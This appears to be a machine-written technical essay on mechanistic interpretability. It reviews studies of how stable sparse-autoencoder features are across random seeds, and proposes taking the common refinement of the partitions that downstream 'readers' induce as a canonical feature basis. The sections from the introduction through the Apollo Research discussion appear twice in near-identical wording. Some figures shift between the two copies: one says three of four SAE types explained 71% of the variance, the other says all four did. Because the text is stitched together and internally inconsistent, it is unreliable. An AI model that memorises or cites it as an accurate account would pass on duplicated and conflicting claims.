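# The common refinement of reader-specific bases as a candidate canonical feature basis

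## Features, dictionaries and the components that read them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by taking apart its internal workings. Much of this work concerns the vectors of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Researchers try to write each vector as a combination of features, which are properties of the input that the network has computed, such as "this text is in French". Each vector can be split up in many ways, and the field has no agreed test for which split the network itself uses. The common refinement of reader-specific bases is a candidate for that split. It is the coarsest decomposition that preserves all the distinctions each later part of the network draws within the vector.

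### Activations and their readers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector, called an activation, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 that much interpretability research still uses, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Masiak (2025) describes the stream as the medium through which layers communicate, with linear reads and writes and nonlinear computations between them.

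Any later component that takes the activation x as input is a reader. Attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, read x by multiplying it by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key sets how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices maps 768 numbers to 64, so x can change along at least 704 dimensions without affecting the head's query.

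The other main block of a layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons. A neuron computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ is a nonlinear function, so its output depends on x only through the number w·x. The output layer multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each possible next token a score.

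This picture leaves out that transformers rescale the activation before most reads, and that a reader several layers up also receives whatever the layers in between have added. An activation halfway up GPT-2 small has six layers above it, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. Counting each head's query, key and value maps separately, that makes 6 × (36 + 3,072) = 18,648 readers, plus the output layer. The architecture doesn't require them all to divide the activation in the same way. For example, a head whose query depends on grammatical number and a neuron whose output depends on the language of the text need not have any directions in common. The directions or distinctions that a reader's own computation uses are its reader-specific basis.

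### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most work on features assumes that each one has a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lays out this view, in which a network represents several active features by adding up their directions, each scaled by its feature's value. The network can represent more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

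For example, suppose a network stores two non-negative features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. No linear readout of h can explain more than half the variance of each feature. A ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, does better. ReLU(h) equals f₁ and ReLU(−h) equals f₂ except on inputs where both features are active, and those inputs become very rare as the features become rarer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that what can be recovered from an activation depends on the class of decoder allowed. At larger scale, it notes that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of simultaneously active features, while sparse optimisation can manage with a width that is linear up to a logarithmic factor. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) makes the related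 point that a network may be unable to use a feature easily even when a hyperplane separates the inputs that have it from those that don't.

The standard tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list f of mostly zero values, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

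$$f(x)=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The loss 𝓛 has a reconstruction term, the squared error, and a sparsity term S, which penalises f for having many or large nonzero entries; λ sets their relative weight. A latent is an entry of f together with its column of the decoder matrix. ReLU (or "standard") SAEs get their sparsity from a penalty on the sum of the entries, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

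The researcher chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. In a well-known case, a latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) split in a larger SAE into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

Splitting is a problem for the idea that SAEs list a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They swapped latents between SAEs of different sizes and trained further SAEs on the decoder directions of existing ones. The results suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete and that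 the latents of large ones are often not atomic.

### Why activations alone have not settled the basis

The simplest candidate basis is the vector's own coordinates. The mathematics of the transformer gives them no special role in the residual stream, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that they are special to some degree in trained models. The paper tentatively attributes this to the per-dimension normalisers in Adam, the usual training algorithm. An effect of the optimiser is a poor reason to regard coordinates as features.

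SAEs use sparsity instead of the coordinate basis to find features. Once latents outnumber dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents reconstruct the same x, and the sparsity term determines which one is used. The learned features then depend on the dictionary size, on λ or k, and on the random initialisation of the weights. The initialisation should make no difference if the activations determine the features.

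The random seed affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in seed and saw identical data in identical order. They matched the latents one to one to maximise average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP of the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared. For a 131,000-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of latents occurred in only one. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew, contrary to the expectation that larger dictionaries converge on the true features. Many of the unshared latents had good explanations,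 so they can't be dismissed as noise.

Agreement is higher in other set-ups. Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between two SAEs of only 3,072 latents each, using a looser rule that compares decoder directions alone. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 over matched pairs for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. This figure is not a share of latents, so it does not contradict the 42%. The similarity ranges from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Their synthetic tests show one reason for disagreement. With 160 latents and only 80 true features, each SAE closely matched the true features (0.95), but two SAEs agreed less with each other (0.77), because several latents could represent the same feature equally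 well and different runs ended up with different ones.

Studies also disagree about which SAE architecture is steadier across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs steadier than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues rank TopK at the top and the standard type well below. The studies differ in training site, sparsity settings and score, and it's unclear which of these explains the opposite rankings.

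In the largest and most informative study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The mean was about 0.75. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 9.8%, the unstable latents, had one in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to a plateau of about 8%. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but at comparable sparsity they explained less of the variance (0.83, compared with 0.89 for TopK).

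Gerasimov and colleagues' next finding is directly relevant to the refinement. Individual unstable latents do not recur across runs, but the subspace they span does. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also account well for the unstable sets of other runs. The team reproduced this effect with 32-dimensional toy activations built from 80 features with generic directions and 20 that lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the 80 nearly perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The activations did not favor any particular basis within the plane.

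A reader's weights could resolve this ambiguity, since a reader may use one direction in such a plane but not its neighbours. However, when the team in the same study masked unstable latents, four for every stable one to make up for their lower firing rate, the model's next-token loss changed only modestly. Readers may therefore make few distinctions that matter where the activations constrain the basis least.

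Agreement between seeds would not prove much by itself, since two SAEs can agree on something the network never uses. The usual quality scores don't rule this out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had a frozen random decoder, a frozen random encoder, or decoder directions that could move only slightly from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a verbal description predicts a latent's firing. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting named concepts from latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. In a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and realistically uneven firing rates, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only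 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Shi and colleagues caution that the unfrozen parts of these baselines still learn, that the editing comparison is informative at only one of the three sites, and that a different test, on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, does separate frozen decoders from trained ones. The baselines therefore show that high scores on the common benchmarks are weak evidence for any particular set of directions, not that SAE directions are arbitrary.

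Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of its SAE latents could still score well, but agreement across seeds fell sharply. Reproducibility across seeds therefore reflects something the network acquired in training.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that better training alone won't fix the problems described so far. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the vectors, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. A method that uses only activations will tend to find features of the activations.

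One of its examples is a model that computes some function of two inputs, x and y. Suppose every pair (x, y) in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the inputs as unrelated. Anyone who studied the activations would find the curve and think it important, although no computation in the model depends on it.

Another example concerns ten neurons that together approximate x². Each computes a ReLU of a scaled and shifted copy of x, and an output vector adds up the ten results with suitable weights. The next stage of the network depends on one direction in this ten-dimensional space. The other nine exist only because the approximation uses ten neurons. The output weights identify the direction that matters, but the ten values do not, so an SAE fitted to those values has no information with which to single it out.

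The third example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents will give each object its own latent, because one active latent per input is sparser than two, so it misses the two variables that the network uses. Changing the sparsity penalty probably won't help. One could build the two-by-two structure into the method by hand, but that would rely on knowing what later layers read, which is information from outside the activations.

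In the post's comments, one reader objected that researchers can use interventions to check, after the fact, whether a feature affects the output. Another argued that the choice between "red square" and "red plus square" hardly matters, because the influence of red on later features can be recovered from the influences of red square and red circle, and the main goal is a human-readable vocabulary. The Apollo researchers replied that this defence would also justify using the network's raw coordinates, which reconstruct the activation perfectly and contain every feature in some combination. They agreed that their own argument is not conclusive.

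I think the disagreement is about the purpose of the decomposition. An SAE that finds red squares is useful if the goal is to learn which concepts an activation carries. Claiming that the SAE has found the canonical units is a stronger claim, and the examples do count against that claim, because each describes two networks that could share the same activations but differ in what they do next.

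## Features, dictionaries and the components that read them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by analyzing its internal workings. Much of the work concerns the vectors of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Researchers try to write each vector as a combination of features, which are properties of the input that the network has computed, such as "this text is in French". But a vector can be split up in many ways, and the field has no agreed test for which split is the one the network itself uses. The common refinement of reader-specific bases is a candidate. It is the coarsest decomposition that preserves all the distinctions within the vector that any later part of the network depends on.

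### Activations and their readers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector, called an activation, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 still used in much interpretability research, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Masiak (2025) describes the stream as the medium through which layers communicate, with linear reads and writes and nonlinear computations between them.

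A reader is any later component that takes the activation x as input. An attention head, which moves information between token positions, reads x in three ways, by multiplying it by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key sets how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. In GPT-2 small, each matrix maps 768 dimensions to 64, so x can change along at least 704 dimensions without affecting the head's query.

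The other main block of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function σ. Its output, σ(w·x + b), therefore depends on the activation x only through the single number w·x. The output layer comes last and multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each possible next token a score.

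This picture omits that transformers rescale the activation before most reads, and that a reader several layers up also receives whatever the layers in between have added. Leaving those aside, an activation halfway up GPT-2 small has 18,648 readers plus the output layer. There are six layers above it, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, which makes 6 × (36 + 3,072) if each head's query, key and value maps count separately. The architecture doesn't require these readers to divide the activation in the same way. A head whose query depends on grammatical number and a neuron whose output depends on the language of the text need not use any of the same directions. A reader-specific basis is the set of directions or distinctions that one reader's computation uses.

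### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most work on features assumes that each one has a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lays out this view, in which a network represents several active features by adding up their directions, each scaled by its feature's value. In superposition, the features outnumber the dimensions, so their directions overlap.

A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, can store two non-negative features. A linear readout of h can explain at most half the variance of each feature. A ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, recovers them better. ReLU(h) equals f₁ and ReLU(−h) equals f₂ unless both features are active, which becomes very uncommon as the features grow rarer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use two features in one dimension in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to show that what one can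 recover from an activation depends on the class of decoder one allows. At larger scale, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of simultaneously active features, while sparse optimisation can work with a width that is linear up to a logarithmic factor. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that a network may be unable to use a feature easily even if a hyperplane separates the inputs that have it from those that don't.

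The standard tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list f of mostly zero values, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

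The loss 𝓛 combines the squared reconstruction error with a sparsity term S, which penalises f for having many or large entries; λ sets the weight of S relative to the error. Each entry of f, together with its column of the decoder matrix, is a latent. ReLU or "standard" SAEs get their sparsity from a penalty on the sum of the entries, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

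The researcher chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite a latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger SAE.

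Splitting is a problem for the hope that SAEs list a network's true features. Leask and colleagues make that hope precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They swapped latents between SAEs of different sizes and trained further SAEs on the decoder directions of existing ones. The results suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic.

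### Why activations alone have not settled the basis

The simplest candidate basis is the vector's own coordinates. The mathematics of the transformer gives them no special status in the residual stream, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that they have some in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to the per-dimension normalisers in Adam, the usual training algorithm. A side effect of the optimiser would be a poor reason to regard coordinates as features.

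SAEs use sparsity rather than the coordinates to identify features. When there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents can reconstruct the same x, and the sparsity term determines which one is used. The learned features also depend on the dictionary size, on λ or k, and on the random seed that initialises the weights, so the activations alone do not determine them.

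The random seed affects which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs that differed only in seed and saw identical data in identical order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding seeds reduced the proportion of unshared latents only slowly, and with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still occurred in just one. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew, the opposite of what one would expect if large dictionaries converged on the true features. Many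 of the unshared latents had good explanations, so they cannot all be dismissed as noise.

Reported agreement between SAEs is higher in other set-ups. Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between two SAEs of only 3,072 latents each, using a looser rule that compares decoder directions alone. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reach about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. That figure is an average cosine similarity over matched pairs, not a share of latents, so it does not contradict the 42%. The similarity ranges from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Their synthetic tests show one reason SAEs disagree. With 160 latents and only 80 true features, each SAE matched the true features closely (0.95), but the SAEs matched each other less well (0.77),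 because several latents could represent one feature about equally well and different runs settled on different ones.

Results also conflict on which SAE architecture is most stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues rank TopK highest and the standard type well below it. The studies differ in training site, sparsity settings and score, and it's unclear which of these differences reverses the ranking.

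In the largest and most informative of these seed studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The mean fraction was about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 9.8% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to a plateau of about 8%. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they explained less of the variance at comparable sparsity (0.83 against 0.89).

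Gerasimov and colleagues then found that individual unstable latents do not recur across runs but the subspace they span does, which bears directly on the refinement. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also account well for the unstable sets of other runs. The team reproduced the effect in a toy setting, with 32-dimensional activations built from 80 features with generic directions and 20 that lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the 80 nearly perfectly, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The activations did not determine a particular basis within the plane.

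A reader's weights could resolve this kind of ambiguity, since a reader may use one direction in such a plane and not its neighbours. But in the same study, the model's next-token loss changed only modestly when the team masked unstable latents, four for every stable one to make up for their lower firing rate. The readers may therefore make few distinctions that matter where the activations least constrain the choice of basis.

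Agreement between seeds would not prove much by itself, since two SAEs can agree on something the network never uses. The usual quality scores don't rule this out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had the decoder frozen at random values, the encoder frozen at random values, or every decoder direction kept close to a random start. On language-model activations, these constrained SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a verbal description predicts a latent's firing. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting named concepts from latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. In a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and realistically uneven firing rates, all four SAE types explained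 about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Shi and colleagues note that the unfrozen parts of these baselines still learn, that the editing comparison is informative at only one of the three sites, and that a different test, on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, separates frozen decoders from trained ones. The baselines therefore show that high scores on the common benchmarks are weak evidence for any particular set of directions, but not that SAE directions are arbitrary.

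Gerasimov and colleagues ran a complementary control on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Automatic explanations of SAE latents could still score well there, but agreement across seeds collapsed. Reproducibility therefore reflects something the network learned in training.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Better SAE training might fix some of these problems, but *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that there is a more fundamental one. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the vectors, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. It argues that a method that works from one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations.

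One of their examples is a model that computes some function of two inputs, x and y. Suppose every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats the inputs as unrelated. Anyone who studied the activations would find the curve and think it important, although no computation in the model depends on it.

Another example concerns ten neurons that together approximate x². Each computes a ReLU of a scaled and shifted copy of x, and an output vector gives the weights for summing the ten results. The next stage of the network depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional space. The other nine exist only because the approximation uses ten neurons. The output weights determine which direction matters, and nothing in the ten values would lead an SAE fitted to them to single it out.

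Suppose a network represents four objects (a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle), and its later layers read colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents will give each object its own latent, because one active latent per input is sparser than two, so it misses colour and shape as separate variables. Changing the sparsity penalty probably won't help. One could build the two-by-two structure into the method by hand, but that would rely on knowledge from outside the activations about what later layers read.

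One commenter on the post objected that interventions can check, after the fact, whether a feature affects the output. Another argued that the choice between "red square" and "red plus square" hardly matters, because the influence of red on later features can be recovered from the influences of red square and red circle, and that the real goal is a human-readable vocabulary. The Apollo side replied that this defence also applies to the network's raw coordinates, which represent the activation perfectly and contain every feature in some combination. They agreed that their own argument is not conclusive.

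The disagreement seems to be about the purpose of the decomposition. An SAE that finds red squares is useful for learning which concepts an activation carries. But the examples do count against the stronger claim that it has found the canonical units, because in each example a second network could have identical activations and use them differently.

### The proposal and where it comes from

The refinement proposal takes the missing information from the readers. For each reader, it finds the distinctions within the activation that change that reader's output, then combines these into one set and adds no others. If one head's output depends on whether the text is French and one neuron's on whether the sentence is a question, the set includes both distinctions. If the activation also reveals the decade in which the text appeared, but no reader's output depends on that, the set leaves it out.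 In the x² example, the output weights are the only reader, so the set contains only the direction they use.

This recipe is appealing partly because it uses no dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random seed. The network's weights determine the readers, so the answer may be unique.

The closest published work is probably *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Its SAEs are trained to preserve the network's final output when their reconstruction replaces the activation, which in effect treats everything downstream as one large reader. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs trained only this way learned different features from different seeds, while variants that also had to match later layers' activations were stable. Information about downstream use is therefore not enough by itself to determine a unique basis, so the refinement has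 to gain something from treating the readers separately.

No paper or post published by early October 2026 appears to state the proposal in this form. The Apollo post recommends using activations or gradients from several layers, or decomposing the weights directly, but does not suggest overlaying the readers' bases. "Common refinement" is a standard mathematical term. Given two ways of cutting a set into parts, it is the collection of all the overlaps between a part from one and a part from the other. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses the term in this sense, but for the pieces into which different tokenizers cut an input, not for readers of an activation. Unattributed claims about the refinement are therefore new derivations that nobody has yet checked in print.

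## What a common refinement is, and what it is not

### Readers as partitions

A reader r treats two activations x and y as the same when r(x) = r(y). On any set of activations, such as all the vectors a network produces at one layer on some body of text, this relation gives a partition, which is a sorting into classes where each activation belongs to exactly one class. For a ReLU neuron, all the activations below the threshold form one class, because the neuron outputs 0 on all of them. Above the threshold, there is a separate class for each value of w·x.

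Different readers give different partitions of the same set. Their common refinement puts two activations together only if every reader does:

$$x\sim y\iff r(x)=r(y)\ \text{for every reader } r$$

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives this definition for any collection of partitions of any set, so it applies to any number of readers and activations. The common refinement always exists because "equal under every reader" is an equivalence relation. For example, if x matches y and y matches z under every reader, then x matches z under every reader. The common refinement is also unique because the condition determines whether each pair of activations belongs together.

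Two activations are in the same cell of the refinement exactly when every reader gives the same output for both. The cells are the non-empty intersections formed by taking one class from each reader. Equivalently, they are the classes of a single combined reader whose output is the list (r₁(x), r₂(x), …).

The common refinement is the right object for the proposal because it keeps every distinction that some reader makes and adds none. A distinction is a pair of activations that a partition puts in different classes. The distinctions of the common refinement are the union of the distinctions of the original partitions (Svozil, 2026, *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics*). Any other partition that keeps them all must separate at least the same pairs, so the common refinement is the coarsest such partition.

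### Finest or coarsest

As a description of the proposal, "the finest decomposition compatible with every reader" has two meanings, one of which is useless.

A partition is compatible with the readers if it keeps every distinction that any of them makes. The common refinement is the coarsest compatible partition, and it is the useful one. The finest compatible partition puts every activation in a class of its own, so it is the same for all networks, whatever their readers do, and carries no information about them.

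Now suppose "compatible" means that every class of every reader lies within a single part, so that any one reader's output is enough to determine which part an activation is in. The coarsest compatible partition is trivial, because a single part containing everything always qualifies. The finest is informative, and it is the common coarsening. Two activations belong to the same part of it exactly when a chain of activations links them, with each consecutive pair in the same class for some reader.

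The literature's terminology makes these two easy to confuse. Svozil places finer partitions higher in the order and calls the common refinement the join, but he warns that "join" and "meet" swap when one orders the underlying equivalence relations by inclusion. Garrabrant also places finer partitions higher but says the opposite convention is more standard.

### Three bits and two readers

Suppose there are eight activations, each labelled by three bits. Reader A's output depends on bits 1 and 2, and reader B's on bits 2 and 3.

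| Activation | Output of A | Output of B | Cell of the refinement | Part of the coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 1 | bit 2 = 0 |
| 001 | 00 | 01 | 2 | bit 2 = 0 |
| 010 | 01 | 10 | 3 | bit 2 = 1 |
| 011 | 01 | 11 | 4 | bit 2 = 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 00 | 5 | bit 2 = 0 |
| 101 | 10 | 01 | 6 | bit 2 = 0 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 7 | bit 2 = 1 |
| 111 | 11 | 11 | 8 | bit 2 = 1 |

Each reader has four classes of two activations. No two activations agree in both output columns, so the refinement has eight cells. Reader A groups 000 with 001 and 100 with 101, and reader B groups 001 with 101, so the coarsening puts all four in one part. Neither reader groups activations that differ in bit 2, the bit both readers use, so the coarsening has two parts, one for each value of that bit.

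The coarsening keeps only some of the distinctions that A and B share. Of the 28 pairs of activations, A separates 24, B separates 24, and both separate 20, but the coarsening separates only 16. The other four are pairs such as 000 and 101, which both readers separate. One reader merges 000 with 001 and the other merges 001 with 101, so the coarsening merges all three.

Eight cells are an awkward description of three bits, because exactly one cell applies to each activation, while the bits are coordinate features, several of which can be 1 at once. The three coordinates carry the same information as the eight cells and also show which reader uses what. But the partition into cells doesn't determine which three coordinates to use. Garrabrant defines a factorisation of a set as a collection of partitions such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element, and he counts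 1,681 factorisations of an eight-element set. By a direct count, 840 of these consist of three yes-or-no coordinates.

If some of the coordinates must together determine A's output and be determined by it, and likewise for B, only four of the 840 choices remain. All four contain bit 2. The second coordinate is either bit 1 or "bits 1 and 2 differ", and the third is either bit 3 or "bits 2 and 3 differ". The partitions don't distinguish these four, but linearity and sparsity can. If the activation stores the bits along three separate directions, no linear function of it equals "bits 1 and 2 differ". Sparsity also favours the plain bits when they are rare. If each is on independently in 10% of activations, "bits 1 and 2 differ" is on in 18%.

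The result also depends on which activations one counts. Suppose only the strings with an even number of 1s ever occur, namely 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two bits then determine the third, so A and B each separate all four strings, and the refinement and the coarsening both have four cells. If instead only 111 is missing, seven cells remain. Garrabrant proves that a set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorisation, with a single factor, so the three bits can't be factors of this set even though they still describe its seven cells. Coordinate features in a real network therefore can't be factors in this strict sense either, because many combinations never occur.

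### Joint and common information

Information theory has long had both constructions. In 1953, Claude Shannon proposed defining the information in a random variable as the variable itself, up to relabelling of its values, rather than as a number of bits. *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) develops this theory with proofs. The joint information of two variables is the pair, which corresponds to the common refinement. Their common information, in the sense of Gács and Körner (1973), is the richest variable that can be computed from each separately, which corresponds to the common coarsening.

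If the three bits are independent fair coins, the readers' joint information is 3 bits and their common information is 1 bit. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, use the same set-up to introduce Gács–Körner common information, which in this case equals the mutual information, the usual measure of statistical dependence. The two usually differ. For example, two jointly Gaussian variables have zero common information unless they are perfectly correlated, even though their mutual information can be arbitrarily large.

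Common information is also fragile. Delsol and colleagues consider two variables with N equally likely values that always agree, and so have log N of common information. If the variables instead disagree with probability ε, then for any ε above zero the disagreements link all the values into one chain and the common information drops to zero. Joint information does not jump like this, because the pair changes by no more than the sum of the changes in the two variables, measured by Shannon's entropy-based distance.

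The same thing happens in the three-bit example if we add a ninth activation on which A's output has bit 2 as 0 and B's output has it as 1. The refinement gains one cell, but the coarsening goes from two parts to one. Thousands of readers in a trained network will surely disagree somewhere, so the common coarsening is a poor candidate for a feature basis, even though it formalises the attractive idea of "what all readers agree on".

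### Subspaces and dictionaries

A partition does not use the vector structure of activations. For a linear reader r(x) = Mx, two activations are in the same class when their difference lies in the null space of M, the set of vectors that M sends to zero. The classes are therefore parallel copies of that null space. Overlaying the partitions of several linear readers gives thinner parallel slices, not the list of directions that a feature basis is supposed to contain.

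*The Objective Indefiniteness Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2012) argues that the vector-space counterpart of a partition is a direct-sum decomposition. Sorting the vectors of a basis into groups gives one, made up of the subspaces that the groups span. Every vector in the space is then a sum of one vector from each subspace, in exactly one way. One decomposition refines another if each of its subspaces lies inside a subspace of the other.

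*The Quantum Logic of Direct-Sum Decompositions* (Ellerman, 2016) defines the common refinement of two decompositions as the set of non-zero intersections of their subspaces, provided that these intersections span the whole space. They do so exactly when a single basis contains a basis for every subspace in both decompositions. Otherwise there is no common refinement, which can easily happen with two linear readers. The common coarsening always exists.

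Suppose the three bits are replaced by three real numbers along three axes. A's decomposition consists of the plane of axes 1 and 2, which A reads, and axis 3, which A ignores. B's consists of the plane of axes 2 and 3, and axis 1. The non-zero intersections are the three coordinate axes, so the refinement has three pieces, whereas the set version had eight cells. The common coarsening is the whole space, but in the set version it had two parts.

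A set has a unique finest partition, but a vector space of dimension two or more has infinitely many finest decompositions, one for each way of splitting it into independent lines. None of these refines all the others, so asking for the finest decomposition does not determine a basis.

A direct-sum decomposition also can't have more subspaces than the space has dimensions, which rules out superposition. Allowing superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than dimensions, as SAEs have. Refinement is less obvious to define for dictionaries, but one workable definition is that dictionary E refines dictionary D if every direction in D is a non-negative combination of at most s directions in E. The common refinement of the readers' dictionaries would then be the smallest dictionary that refines each of them.

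Under this definition, the common refinement depends heavily on the limit s. With s = 1, it is the readers' dictionaries pooled together, with repeated directions dropped. With s as large as the dimension d, d + 1 well-chosen directions are enough for any set of readers, because non-negative combinations of them reach every vector. Neither extreme is a plausible feature basis. For s in between, the smallest dictionary may not be unique. A larger dictionary is also not necessarily finer in this sense. Leask and colleagues found that latents of large SAEs often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

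### When the readers together lose nothing

The set version avoids all these difficulties, but it may be trivial. If the readers' combined output determines the activation, every cell of the common refinement contains one activation, so the construction just returns the original set of activations.

Several readers can together determine a variable even if each preserves little of it. Delsol and colleagues study when several lossy functions of a variable determine it, and they give the Chinese remainder theorem as an example. The remainder of a number on division by 3 has three possible values, and the remainder on division by 5 has five. Together, the two remainders identify any whole number from 0 to 14.

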